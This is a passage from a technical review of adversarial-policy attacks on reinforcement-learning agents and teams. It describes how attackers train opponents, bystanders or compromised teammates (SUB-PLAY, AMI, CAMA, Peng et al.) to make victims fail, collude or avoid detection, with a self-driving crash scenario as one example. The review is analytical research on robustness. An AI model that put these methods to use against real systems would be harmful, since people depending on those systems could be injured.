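Here o and a are the victim's next observation and action in a recorded game, while ô and â are the ones the attacker predicts if its own agent follows its updated policy. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation produces a large change in its action. The reasoning is that a well-trained victim normally acts close to optimally, so pushing it away from its usual action will tend to make it play worse.

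To calculate this, the attacker trains two extra networks on recorded games. One predicts the victim's next observation, and the other imitates the victim's policy. The attacker therefore has to know the victim's observations and actions at each step, but not its weights.

The weight λ is high at steps where the victim's action depends mainly on the adversary, and low at other steps. Wu and colleagues estimate this dependence from the imitation network's gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects the network's output.

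In You Shall Not Pass, the method raised the average win rate from about 50% to about 60%. The average stayed near 50% with a constant λ and fell to about 40% with a randomly varying one, so the gain came from applying the extra term at the right moments, not from the term alone. The method also reached a 50% win rate after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. Using the victim's real network instead of the imitation made little difference, so an attacker gains little from having the weights.

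### Games that are not zero-sum

Rewarding an adversary for winning works well in a zero-sum game. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that many games are not zero-sum. A draw may give both players the same penalty, and a strategy game may reward players for collecting resources. In such games, an adversary can raise its own score without harming the victim.

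Guo and colleagues instead train the adversary to maximise the difference

V_α(s) − V_ν(s)

where V_α and V_ν are the returns that the adversary and the victim can expect from state s. Because the victim is fixed, both depend only on the adversary's policy. The algorithm estimates how much each action would change the two values, then favours actions that raise the first or lower the second. Guo and colleagues prove that an idealised version never reduces the difference from one update to the next. The version they run approximates this by limiting the size of each update, as PPO does. The attacker has to know the victim's reward at every step, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic because games usually display scores and losses.

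The largest gain was in StarCraft II, where the new adversary won 98% of games and the adversary from Gleave and colleagues' method won 31%. The new adversary seems to win largely by playing StarCraft well, or at least by means that don't depend on the victim seeing it, rather than by confusing the victim. When Guo and colleagues hid the new adversary from the victim, the victim's rate of wins and draws rose only from 2% to 24%. Hiding the older adversary raised that rate from 64% to 98%.

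In Sumo Ants, the new adversary still rarely won, but it avoided defeat in about 88% of games by jumping out of the arena. Under the rules Guo and colleagues used, the game is a draw if a player falls without touching its opponent. Gleave and colleagues had counted such a fall as a loss and penalised draws as heavily as defeats, so their adversary would have gained nothing by jumping. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method can exploit unfair rules as well as weak policies. The jump counts as an attack only if a draw is a failure for the victim. In that case, there may be no sumo policy that can prevent it, and the failure would be unavoidable in the same sense as in the two-lane example.

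Guo and colleagues' masked-victim test provides little information about this game because it counts draws as successes for the victim. The victim won or drew 86% of games with normal sight and 87% when masked, but both rates would also be high if many games were forced draws.

### Rewards for exploring

An adversary that finds a mediocre trick early may never try anything else. Most methods explore only by adding random noise to the agent's actions. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, add an exploration bonus, in a method they call IMAP. The adversary maximises

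J = J_attack + τ J_bonus

where J_attack depends only on how often the victim fails. The attacker needs neither the victim's reward nor a model of its policy.

Zheng and colleagues tested four bonuses:

- State coverage pays the adversary for spreading its visits evenly over the possible states.
- Policy coverage pays it for reaching states that its earlier versions rarely visited.
- The risk bonus pays it for driving the victim towards a chosen bad state, by default the victim's starting position.
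- Divergence pays it for acting differently from its own past policies.

For both kinds of coverage, the algorithm estimates how rare a state is from its distance to similar states in stored games. A state with no close neighbours gets a larger bonus.

This kind of bonus can also distract the adversary, which might keep exploring after it has found a good attack. Zheng and colleagues therefore weight the bonus by τ = 1/(1 + λ), starting with λ = 0 so that the bonus has full weight. Whenever an update makes the attack less successful, they increase λ to reduce that weight.

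With the policy-coverage bonus and this correction, IMAP won 83.91% of games in You Shall Not Pass, while the original attack won 59% when Zheng and colleagues reran it. Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also reran the original attack, so the new methods can be roughly compared. The three teams trained for different lengths of time, so each new method is best judged against the rerun in its own row.

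| Adversary's wins in You Shall Not Pass | Rerun of the original attack | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | about 50% | about 60% |
| Guo and colleagues | 52% | 74% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 59% | 83.91% |

All three reruns fall well short of 86%, which suggests that figure came from a lucky training run. IMAP also wins differently. Its adversary intercepts the runner and knocks it over, whereas the adversary from the rerun of the original attack lay on the ground and often failed. Better exploration seems to have led the attacker back towards ordinary blocking. IMAP's wins still count towards the runner's exploitability, which covers every way of losing, but they are weaker evidence that the runner has a strange blind spot.

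### Attack rewards written by a language model

Wu, Guo and Zheng and their colleagues each designed one objective by hand and used it for every victim. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a separate reward function for each victim. Given a description of the game, the model proposes several candidates, and the attacker trains briefly with each. A second language model compares the training records and picks the best candidate, which the first model builds on in the next round. In sumo, the resulting rewards include penalties for tilting and bonuses for unbalancing the opponent.

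The method then looks for critical states, where one bad action by the victim does the most harm. To find them, a separate policy learns when to replace the victim's action with a random one to reduce the victim's return as much as possible, with a limit on the number of replacements. The adversary gets extra reward for changing the victim's behaviour in the states this policy selects. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks in several environments. However, the search for critical states needs a simulator in which the attacker can override the victim's actions. Training therefore takes more control over the victim than Gleave and colleagues assumed, although the finished adversary controls only its own actions.

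### Beyond two players

In all these games, the victim has learned to watch its opponent because it can't win otherwise. The masked-victim test and Wu and colleagues' choice of moments both rely on this. A policy trained among harmless bystanders may have learned to ignore them. That could protect it from confusing behaviour, or it could mean it hasn't learned how to respond when a bystander blocks its path. Two-player games can't be used to test which is true because they have no bystanders.

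The reward is also simpler to define in a two-player game, because the blocker wins when the runner fails. Rewarding the blocker for winning is enough to train an attack. A neutral agent has no match to win, so its designer has to decide which observable events count as harm to the victim. Bystanders ordinarily cause few failures, so even a modest attack could make a large difference to the victim's failure rate.

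Third parties add effects that no two-player game contains. If an attacker makes one car brake on a motorway, the cars behind it also react, and their reactions may prevent a crash or cause a worse one. The attack methods may also be hard to extend to more agents. Wu and colleagues expect that their approach would need a separate term for each pair of agents, which would mean more than 25 terms for more than five agents and make training hard to tune. Guo and colleagues note that beating a team would require a group of adversaries that learn to cooperate, and that their two-player method does not address how the group would share information.

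## Experiments against teams, in simulation and with physical robots

An attacker can oppose a trained team or act as one of its members. Ma and colleagues studied the first case with an attack called SUB-PLAY. The attacker controls a whole team, but its agents see only part of the game, while the victims see all of it.

The tests used two simple two-dimensional games. In Predator-prey, the victims are a team of predators that try to run into the prey. The attacker controls the prey, which are faster, and the victims fail if the prey escape. World Communication adds food for the prey, a forest that hides anyone inside, and a lead predator that sees everyone and can signal to the others.

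Ma and colleagues limited the prey's view in three ways. An uncertainty limit hides each predator at random with a fixed probability. A distance limit hides predators beyond a certain range, and a region limit hides those in the forest. The prey still receive their full reward in training, whereas a neutral agent with a limited view may not.

### One subpolicy for each number of visible victims

A prey that can see three predators needs to respond differently from one that can see none. Ma and colleagues argue that when a single network has to learn all these cases at once, its training may never converge, or may converge on a poor strategy. SUB-PLAY instead divides the game into subgames by the number of predators in view. With N predators there are N + 1 subgames, covering 0 to N visible predators, and each prey trains a separate subpolicy for each subgame.

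Some subgames are rare, however. If a prey sees each predator with probability μ, the share of time steps at which it sees exactly k of them is

f_k = C(N, k) · μ^k · (1 − μ)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k predators out of N. With three predators and μ = 0.75, a prey sees two of them 42% of the time and all three another 42%, but it sees none only 1.6% of the time. The subpolicy for an empty view would get almost no practice. Under a distance limit, the shares also shift during training. In one experiment, the share of steps with no predator in view rose from 3% to 14%, presumably because the prey were learning to keep away.

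SUB-PLAY therefore shares experience between subgames. Each time step produces a record of what the prey observed, what it did, the reward it received and what it observed next. The record goes to the subgame it came from, and the algorithm may also copy it to others. The probability of a copy from subgame j to subgame k is

(0.5 − f_k + σ)^(|j − k| / √(N + 1))

where σ is the standard deviation of the shares, and the result cannot exceed 1. (If subgame k already takes up more than half of all steps, σ alone replaces the sum in the first bracket.) In the example above, a record with one visible predator has a roughly 80% chance of reaching the subgame with none, and a record with three visible predators has a little over 50%. Rare subgames therefore receive more copies, and most of these come from similar situations.

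After training, a fixed rule counts the predators in view and switches to the matching subpolicy. This switch involves no learning.

Dividing the game into subgames did not help the attacker by itself. In one setting with two prey and three predators, the predators caught prey trained with an ordinary adversarial policy in 78% of episodes, and prey that used subgames without sharing in 83%. Sharing lowered the rate to 62%, and it fell to 58% when the attacker also kept the best version of each subpolicy found so far.

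For larger teams, the attacker can use coarser subgames that each cover a range of visible victims, such as 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 out of eight. In a test with three predators, going from one subgame to two lowered the catch rate from 74% to 64%, while going from three to four lowered it only from 61% to 59%. Training took about 20 minutes with one subgame and 43 with four, so most of the benefit requires little extra training time.

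### Prey that run for the edge

Across all team sizes and both learning algorithms that Ma and colleagues tested, SUB-PLAY reduced the predators' performance to 51.98% of a baseline under uncertainty limits, 55.71% under distance limits and 59.07% under the region limit. The performance measure combines the share of episodes with a catch and the number of collisions per episode.

The baseline is the predators' performance against prey that move at a fixed speed in a fixed direction and turn at random after a collision. Prey that ignore predators should be easy to improve on, so this comparison favors the attack. The table covers games with two prey and three predators, and adds two harder comparisons, with prey from ordinary self-play and with prey from the attack that Gleave and colleagues introduced.

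| Limit on the prey's view | Catch rate with rule-based prey | With self-play prey | With an ordinary adversarial policy | With SUB-PLAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of hiding each predator | 90% | 92% | 78% | 58% |
| 50% chance of hiding each predator | 92% | 92% | 73% | 58% |
| Shortest viewing distance | 94% | 94% | 73% | 56% |
| Longest viewing distance | 92% | 94% | 67% | 59% |
| Forest (World Communication) | 84% | 70% | 72% | 49% |

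In Predator-prey, prey trained through self-play escaped no more often than the rule-based prey. This suggests that the result came from training against these particular predators, not from the weak baseline.

The attack also worked when the prey could not see any predators. With one of the learning algorithms, the predators caught fully sighted prey in 62.6% of episodes and blind prey in 63.8%. The subgames do not affect either figure, because the number of visible predators never changes. Ma and colleagues suggest that maximising reward is enough to find an adversarial policy, even without observing the victim.

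Their recordings suggest a simpler explanation. The prey run to the edge of the map at full speed, in different directions, and then stay there while trying to get around predators and obstacles. In World Communication, they ignore the food and don't hide in the forest. The prey are faster than the predators, and the victims' training episodes averaged only 25 steps, so running to the edge may often be enough wherever the predators are.

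This makes the attack weaker evidence of a blind spot than the contorted blocker in You Shall Not Pass. A masked-victim test can't show whether there is one, because predators can't chase prey they can't see. The predators' networks did show unusual activations, but prey at the edge of the map could cause those without confusing the predators. Some of the loss may also be unavoidable for any team of slower predators. Ma and colleagues don't estimate how high a catch rate such a team could guarantee.

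The strategy transferred poorly to rule-based predators. Depending on the limit, these predators caught rule-based prey in 23% to 30% of episodes and SUB-PLAY prey in 28% to 44%, so the attack helped the victims. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the prey's constant top speed, which makes accidental collisions more likely, and to the prey's poor evasion of nearby predators. The Go adversary was similarly specialised, beating KataGo but losing to a novice.

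Poor transfer does not make the rule-based predators a safer choice. Even under attack, the trained predators caught the prey in 49% to 59% of episodes, a higher rate than the rule-based predators reached under any of the same limits. An attacker could also train new prey against the rule-based team.

### A teammate that misleads the others

One compromised member can be enough to defeat a team. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) altered the observations of a single StarCraft unit so that it chose harmful actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. In Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), Li and colleagues instead controlled one member directly and trained it to mislead the others through its behaviour.

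The attacker first needs a measure of how much its actions affect its teammates. A common choice is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the attacker's action reduces uncertainty about a teammate's next action:

I = H(a′ | s, a_ν) − H(a′ | s, a_ν, a_α)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a′ is the teammate's next action. The state is s, the victims' current actions are a_ν and the attacker's is a_α.

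The attacker can make the second term small, and so increase I, just by choosing actions that fit what its teammates will do anyway. Because the victims' policies are fixed and the attacker's is not, Li and colleagues expect training to favor this easier option and make the attacker conform to the team. They therefore drop the second term, so the rest of I measures only the attacker's influence on the victims.

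AMI also sets a target action for each teammate, because a teammate whose behaviour is uncertain may still be doing well. A separate network learns to predict what each teammate will do next. AMI averages the network's predictions over the actions the attacker might take, weighted by how often the attacker's policy chooses them. The attacker earns more reward the closer this average is to the target.

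Suppose the target action for a marine is to retreat, and the marine retreats 70% of the time if the attacker moves left and 20% if the attacker moves right. An attacker that picks each direction half the time makes the marine retreat 45% of the time on average, while one that always moves left makes it retreat 70% of the time. AMI's reward is therefore higher for always moving left, whereas mutual information is higher for the mixture because an action that never varies carries no information.

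A second learner, which Li and colleagues call the targeted adversarial oracle, picks the targets. It observes the full state and learns from the same measure of harm as the attacker, so it should find actions that hurt the team over the whole episode, not just at the next step. It also has to adapt to how much the attacker can influence the teammates. If they hardly respond, a small deviation may do more harm than a drastic target they will never reach. The oracle's feedback is indirect because its targets affect the game only by changing the attacker's objective.

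The attacker then maximises

r = r_attack + λ · r_influence

where λ sets the weight of the influence term. After training, the attacker no longer needs the oracle or the prediction network.

### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues tested AMI on 12 simulated tasks, six in SMAC and six in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot and all share the aim of moving it quickly in one direction. AMI earned a higher attacker's reward than every rival attack in 10 of the tasks. The rivals included the attacks by Gleave et al., Wu et al. and Guo et al., adapted to a team of victims. In SMAC, the attacker's reward depends on the losses of both armies, so it does not show how many more battles the team lost.

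Li and colleagues removed the method's two new parts in turn in two tasks and found that both contributed. When they restored the second entropy term, the attack on a simulated running robot did worse than the method of Gleave and colleagues, which has no influence term. Rewarding plain mutual information also tended to weaken the attack, more so at higher weights.

The recorded behaviour is clearest on the StarCraft map 10m_vs_11m, where ten marines, one of them the attacker, face eleven. Early in the battle, the oracle's target action for two marines is to move north, while others head straight for the enemy in the east. The team splits into two groups that arrive at different times, and the first group faces the whole enemy army alone.

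A well-trained team shoots at one enemy at a time, because each kill reduces the number of enemies shooting back. Under attack, the surviving marines then choose different targets and fail to eliminate enemy units. The oracle's targets also contribute to this, because they assign different enemies to different marines.

### The test on physical robots

Li and colleagues also ran what they believe was the first test of adversarial policies on physical robots. Ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots started at random positions in an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. One was the attacker, whose reward increased with the distances between the robots.

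Over ten runs per attack method, AMI's average reward was 5.43 higher than the best rival's, and its advantage over every rival was statistically significant. Under the other attacks, the nine victims gathered as usual while the attacker drove away. Under AMI, one victim left the group and joined the attacker.

The attacker's score reflects both its own distance from the group and its influence on the other robots. With ten robots, the score adds up the distances between all 45 pairs. If the attacker stops at distance d from the nine victims, and they stand close together, the total is 9d even though every victim has done its job. If one victim joins the attacker, leaving eight in the group, the total rises to 16d. Counting only the distances between victims would separate the two effects better, because that total is zero in the first case and 8d in the second.

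AMI's advantage over the rival attackers is hard to explain by the attacker's absence alone, since the rivals also drove away. The misled robot is direct evidence that the attacker influenced a victim, but Li and colleagues show it in a photograph of a final state and don't report how many of the ten runs it happened in. Eight of the nine victims still completed the task, so the attack disrupted the group without stopping most of it.

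### The lost-teammate objection

A compromised teammate stops doing its own job, and it may also make the others do theirs badly. Peng and colleagues object that the loss of the teammate's own work may be enough to explain a team's failure. The StarCraft results are open to this objection. On 10m_vs_11m, the team starts with ten marines against eleven, and the attacker later walks towards the enemy and dies. The other nine would then be fighting eleven even if the attacker had no influence on how they played.

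The objection is even stronger for Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where the "teammate" is part of a body. A robot with one joint working against the rest will probably slow down however well the other joints respond. The attack by Lin and colleagues shows how much damage one unit's bad actions can do, but not how much of that damage comes from losing the unit and how much from its effect on the others.

Li and colleagues compared AMI only with other learned attacks, not with a teammate that was absent, idle or acting at random. The other attacks also deprived the team of a useful member, so AMI's advantage suggests that it does more than that. It could be influencing its teammates, but it could also be wasting its own unit more efficiently, for instance by getting it killed sooner.

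The missing control is the same team with an ineffective member in the attacker's place. Suppose a team wins 95% of its battles at full strength, 60% with an idle member and 20% with the trained attacker. Losing a working member then accounts for 35 percentage points of the drop, and the attack accounts for another 40. Other ineffective members may do more damage than an idle one, so the control should also include units that act at random or walk straight into enemy fire.

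Those runs would still not show that the attacker misleads its teammates, since it can also do harm by blocking their paths or drawing enemies towards them. A masked-victim test, which hides the attacker from its teammates' observations, could help. In SMAC, a dead teammate and one out of view look the same, so hiding the attacker would not show the victims anything unfamiliar. If hiding it restored much of the win rate, the attacker was doing harm through what its teammates saw. The test also needs a run that hides an uncompromised teammate in the same way, because the team may rely on seeing that member.

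Chen and colleagues add their traitors to a complete team. Any extra unit can get in the way, so the right comparison is an added unit that stands still or moves at random.

Healthy teammates may also make up for a lost one. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) call this cooperative resistance in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They study teams that must keep a safety cost, such as a penalty for collisions, below a limit. They prove that when a team is at the limit and some members start to raise the cost, the others can cancel a small increase, as long as their own actions affect the cost.

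The proof shows only that such a response exists. A fixed policy may never have learned it, particularly if every member was always working during training. The damage from an idle member therefore depends on how well the team has learned to manage without it. A team that fails this control has a weakness that doesn't involve deception.

### Several colluding teammates

An attacker who compromises several team members can cause harm that no single compromised member could cause alone. For example, two drones flying 1.5 metres apart stay clear of each other if one drifts a metre towards the other, but they collide if both do. Zhu and colleagues therefore choose the harmful actions of all compromised agents together, assuming that the healthy agents respond as well as they can. Their attack alters observations and needs full knowledge of the victims, so it is not an adversarial policy in the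 sense used here.

They also prove an upper limit on the added safety cost, which grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only linearly with the size of the alteration. The actual damage may grow more slowly, but the limit suggests that a defender should worry more about additional compromised agents than about larger alterations.

In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested collusion between adversarial policies on four StarCraft maps, with two to four compromised members. A neural network combines the colluding members' observations into a shared summary, and each attacker acts on both that summary and its own observations. They compared this attack with five earlier ones, including AMI, in which each compromised member acts independently.

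Collusion gave attackers the highest reward in all 12 combinations of map and number of attackers, but only by about 0.1% to 6.5% over the best independent attack. The gains were larger on maps with several types of unit in mixed formations. Niu and colleagues also tested variants that behave normally some of the time to avoid detection, and these generally earned somewhat less reward.

The number of attackers mattered much more than their coordination. On the map 8m, going from two colluding attackers to four raised their reward from 13.68 to 17.07, while collusion never added more than 0.39. Four attackers are half of the team's eight marines, so the objection that the damage comes simply from losing teammates is even more serious here. The main comparison again includes only learned attacks.

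Independent attackers may sometimes interfere with each other. On one map, AMI's reward fell from 18.28 with three attackers to 17.64 with four, which Niu and colleagues attribute to interference. The fall could also be chance, because the standard deviation with four attackers was almost as large, at 0.56 over five runs. In teams of language-model agents, *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also found that collusion raised attack success rates by up to 15% compared with individual attacks.

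### Coordination failures without an attacker

Marines can arrive late or scatter their fire even without an attacker, so it helps to know how often a team miscoordinates on its own. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices among the agents rather than from one agent's inability to act well alone.

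The DisQ method looks for starting states in which the agents predict different returns for the episode. The agents share a reward, so their highest Q-values should be similar. If one agent predicts a return of 100 and another predicts 20, at least one of them is wrong. DisQ adds up the differences in highest Q-value over all pairs of agents and runs a test only if the total exceeds a threshold, set so that about 10% of random starting states qualify. Computing the total doesn't require playing the episode.

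In one game, an agent tells another which landmark to go to, and each agent had trained its own network. Random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes, a rate of 5%. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the worst starting states found so far, raised the failure rate to 11%. Adding DisQ raised it to 23%, with 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes.

How much DisQ helps depends on the game. In a game where three agents sharing one network had to cover three landmarks, it reduced the genetic algorithm's failure rate from 21% to 6%. But in a game about fighting zombies, 63% to 85% of failures never involved a large disagreement, so no test based on disagreement could have predicted them.

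These tests also count an episode as a failure whenever the team's reward is unusually low, which one incompetent agent could cause. Gross and colleagues checked whether failures coincided with visible signs of poor coordination. In a two-agent version of the landmark-covering game, with separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes. Low reward is therefore associated with miscoordination but doesn't prove it.

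DisQ can't be applied directly to the victims of AMI or CAMA, because both teams learned with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO that gives no separate Q-values for each agent. DisQ also examines only starting states, whereas a compromised teammate does its damage during play. In 60% of failures in the two-agent game just described, a large disagreement appeared only after the episode had begun. A more direct test for AMI would be to take states from the middle of attacked battles, return the attacker's unit to its original policy and see whether the team recovers.

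## How a neutral agent learns to attack

Because a neutral agent has no match of its own to win, Peng and colleagues base its reward on the ways the victims' task can fail. The agent can't see most of these failures, so they train a second neural network to estimate the reward from what the agent does see. Several neutral agents then learn together using QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams.

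### What the attacker can do and know

Peng and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to make one brand of self-driving car crash for commercial advantage. They argue that hacking those cars would take professionals thousands of hours and might still fail, whereas the attacker can put its own cars on the same road.

The attacker cannot access the victims' networks or rewards, so it has to rely on its agents' partial views during an episode and on the victims' result and condition at the end. According to Peng and colleagues, most earlier work on adversarial policies implicitly assumed that the attacker had a full view of the environment at every step and used it to calculate its reward. That assumption is natural in a two-player game, but in an open system with many third parties, no single agent can see everything that matters to the victims.

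### Failure paths

The simplest reward for an attacker would be the victims' reward with the sign reversed. Peng and colleagues reject this because the victims' reward is usually private. They also argue that nearly all the feedback would be negative at first, which makes it hard for training to converge. But the difficulty comes from rewards that don't vary, not from their sign. An attacker that gets −1 in every episode learns as little as one that always gets 0, because a constant reward gives it no way to tell a better attack from a worse one.

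The alternative starts from failure paths, which are observable ways the victims' task can go wrong. Two of these, damage to the victims and delay to their task, apply to many tasks. For self-driving cars, the examples are colliding, failing to arrive within the time limit, and breaking a traffic rule by driving against the flow.

Each failure path gives a signal at every step, and the attacker's reward is the weighted sum

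r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose damage has a weight of 0.7 and delay a weight of 0.3. If the damage signal at one step is 0.2 and the delay signal is 0.5, the reward for that step is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29.

The attacker sets the weights by hand for each task, according to how much each path seems to contribute to failure. Peng and colleagues describe this as quick and simple, but they don't report the weights they used. Poorly chosen weights could make the attack fail. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, warn that agents trained on hand-designed rewards may find ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a bystander that earns most of its reward from damage could learn to get five of the eight marines killed in battles that the team still wins.

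The signals are also hard to calculate in practice. The attacker has to know at every step how much damage each victim has taken and how far the task has progressed, but the neutral agents can't see this when the victims are out of view.

### Estimating the reward from a partial view

Peng and colleagues therefore estimate the reward with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and learns what to keep in memory. At each step t, it takes the neutral agents' observations and outputs one number, r̂ₜ, as the reward for the whole attacking party. Nobody knows the correct reward for a single step, so the network trains on the total for the episode:

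L = (R − Σ r̂ₜ)²

The target R is 0 if the victims complete their task and a large positive number if they fail.

Suppose the victims fail, R is 10 and the episode has three steps. If the network's estimates are 2, 3 and 4, they add up to 9 and the loss is 1. Estimates of 0, 0 and 9 also give a loss of 1. The total alone doesn't determine which step deserves the credit, although the attacker would learn quite different things about its first two actions from the two sets of estimates.

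This target does not use the failure paths or their weights, so a battle that the team wins with one survivor counts the same as one it wins without losses. The weighted sum supplies step-by-step rewards only in a rule-based version of the method, which Peng and colleagues use as a baseline. That version needs the full state. The part of the method that works without the full state therefore loses most of what the failure paths were supposed to add.

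The attacker could get some of this back, because it knows the condition of every victim at the end of an episode. For example, it could set R to 0.7 times the share of marines lost plus 0.3 times the share of the time limit used. If a team won after losing five of its eight marines and using 60% of the time limit, the target would be about 0.62 instead of 0. This would again risk rewarding damage that doesn't lead to failure, but it would give the attacker something to learn from before the victims' first defeat.

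The victim team may rarely lose early in training. If it wins 95% of its battles, the estimator gets a nonzero target about once in 20 episodes. If it never fails, every target is 0, and the estimator can reach zero loss by always outputting 0. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) avoids this problem in a related network by waiting to train it until there are more than 256 episodes with at least two different outcomes. Peng and colleagues don't describe a similar safeguard, so their attack seems to depend on some victims failing by chance while the neutral agents are still untrained.

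Even with a partial view, the neutral agents can receive rewards that are correct on average. Suppose they see exactly the same things in many episodes, and the victims fail in 60% of them. If a failure counts as 10 and any other outcome as 0, the total reward that minimises the squared loss is the average outcome, 6, so the agents earn 6 in each of these episodes. This average depends on how the agents currently behave, so the estimator has to keep training as they improve.

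### Other ways of spreading a delayed reward

Research on spreading a final reward over earlier steps began years before this attack and continues today. *RREDCoT* (2026), for example, applies the idea to segments of a language model's reasoning.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) also uses an LSTM, but this one predicts the final outcome after every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction. If the predicted outcome is 2 after the first step, 5 after the second and 9 after the third, the rewards are 2, 3 and 4. If the true outcome is 10, RUDDER adds the missing 1 at the end. Credit therefore goes to the steps that changed the prospects of success, although prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

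The correction at the end makes the total equal the true outcome in every episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that spreading a reward in this way leaves the best policies unchanged when there is no discounting. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran prove a similar result for teams in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

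Peng and colleagues' estimator doesn't have this guarantee, because its totals only approximate the outcome. Discounting can also change which attack looks best. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 have the same undiscounted total as rewards of 0, 0 and 9, but with γ = 0.9 the first set is worth 2 + 2.7 + 3.24 = 7.94 at the start of the episode and the second is worth 7.29.

Their loss has the same form as one that Ren and colleagues started from. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) used least squares in a simpler setting, where the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. In that setting, several episodes together can determine rewards that a single episode can't. For example, if the total reward is 5 for an episode that passes through situations A and B, 7 for one through B and C, and 6 for one through A and C, then the rewards for A, B and C must be 2, 3 and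 4.

This doesn't work for an LSTM, because its output can depend on everything earlier in the episode. If it can detect the last step, it can output 0 until then and the whole predicted outcome at the end. This solution fits the totals as well as any other, so more episodes don't rule it out, but it leaves the attacker with the same delayed reward as before.

Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and deal with it by making the network predict the outcome from a random subset of steps. In the example with an outcome of 10, suppose the method picks one step out of three and multiplies its estimate by three. Estimates of 2, 3 and 4 give predictions of 6, 9 and 12, with an average squared error of 7. Estimates of 0, 0 and 9 give predictions of 0, 0 and 27, with an average squared error of 163. Training therefore strongly favors the first set. Xiao and colleagues get a similar effect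 by adding the variance of the step rewards to the loss.

Both methods favour an even spread, which is wrong if a single move caused the failure. In a task where agents push a ball together, Xiao and colleagues found much worse results both without the variance penalty and with a very large one.

They also tested their method on three SMAC maps, training agents with QMIX and giving a reward only at the end of each battle. Their network, which uses attention instead of an LSTM, had the highest win rate on two maps. An LSTM method adapted from Arjona-Medina and colleagues did much worse on two of the maps. On 2s3z, the win rate was about 10% lower when the agents learned only from the redistributed reward than from a mixture of it and the original.

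Peng and colleagues use an LSTM without a variance penalty and train on its estimates alone. These findings cast some doubt on that design, but they don't show that it fails, because the two LSTMs have different objectives. Xiao and colleagues' final reward also reflected how well the team had fought, while the attacker's target records only success or failure.

Another approach divides the reward among the agents as well as over time. *TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) estimates each agent's share at each step and scales the shares so that they add up to the final reward. Peng and colleagues' estimator gives the whole attacking party a single reward, which QMIX divides among the neutral agents.

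### Training several neutral agents with QMIX

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2020) describes QMIX, a method for agents that train together but have to act separately. Each agent i has its own network, which gives a value Qᵢ to each of the agent's possible actions. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot, an estimate of the whole team's return.

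When the agents act, each one picks the action with its own highest value. These separate choices also maximise Q_tot if raising one agent's value never lowers the total:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The monotonicity condition lets agents choose their actions separately and still maximise the team's total value, Q_tot. For example, suppose that in some state Q_tot = 2Q₁ + 0.5Q₂. The first agent values left at 3 and right at 1, and the second values left at 4 and right at 6. If each picks its higher-valued action, the total is 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, the highest possible. If the second weight were −0.5, the total would be higher when the second agent chose its lower-valued action, so separate choices would no longer maximise it.

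QMIX enforces the condition by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Other networks, called hypernetworks, generate these weights from the environment's state, so an agent's influence can vary from state to state. The condition also reduces computation. Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 joint actions, but QMIX finds the best one by comparing ten values for each agent.

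Training reduces the squared difference between Q_tot and the target

y = r + γ max Q_tot(next state)

where r is the reward for the current step and the maximum is over the team's next joint actions. A periodically updated copy of the networks calculates the second term, which keeps the target steadier. Suppose the estimator gives a reward of 2, γ is 0.9 and the best value in the next state is 5. The target is then 6.5. If Q_tot is currently 6, training raises it, and the correction passes back through the mixing network to each agent. With the weights in the earlier example, the first agent's value gets four times as strong a correction as the second's.

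The monotonicity condition limits the kinds of cooperation that QMIX can represent. Suppose it takes two neutral marines to block a passage, and blocking the right-hand passage does more harm. One of Rashid and colleagues' examples has payoffs that fit this case:

| | Second marine goes left | Second marine goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First marine goes left | 2 | 1 |
| First marine goes right | 1 | 8 |

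The first marine should go left or right to match the second. Its own values can't express this, because it must use them to rank the two actions before it knows what the other marine is choosing. The problem applies only to choices made at the same time step. If the second marine sees the first move, it can adjust, so the limitation may matter little in a battle that lasts many steps.

A more serious difficulty is that the hypernetworks normally use the full state during training, and the attacker isn't supposed to have it. Peng and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't store the state and gives the mixing network only the agents' values, but they don't explain what replaces the state. The attacker could use the neutral agents' combined observations instead, or use value decomposition networks (VDN), a simpler method that adds up the agents' values and needs no state. Peng and colleagues say their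 attack also works with VDN. But Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX needs the state to perform consistently across StarCraft tasks. If the attack experiments used the standard version of QMIX, the neutral agents' training relied on the full state even though their reward did not.

### The training loop

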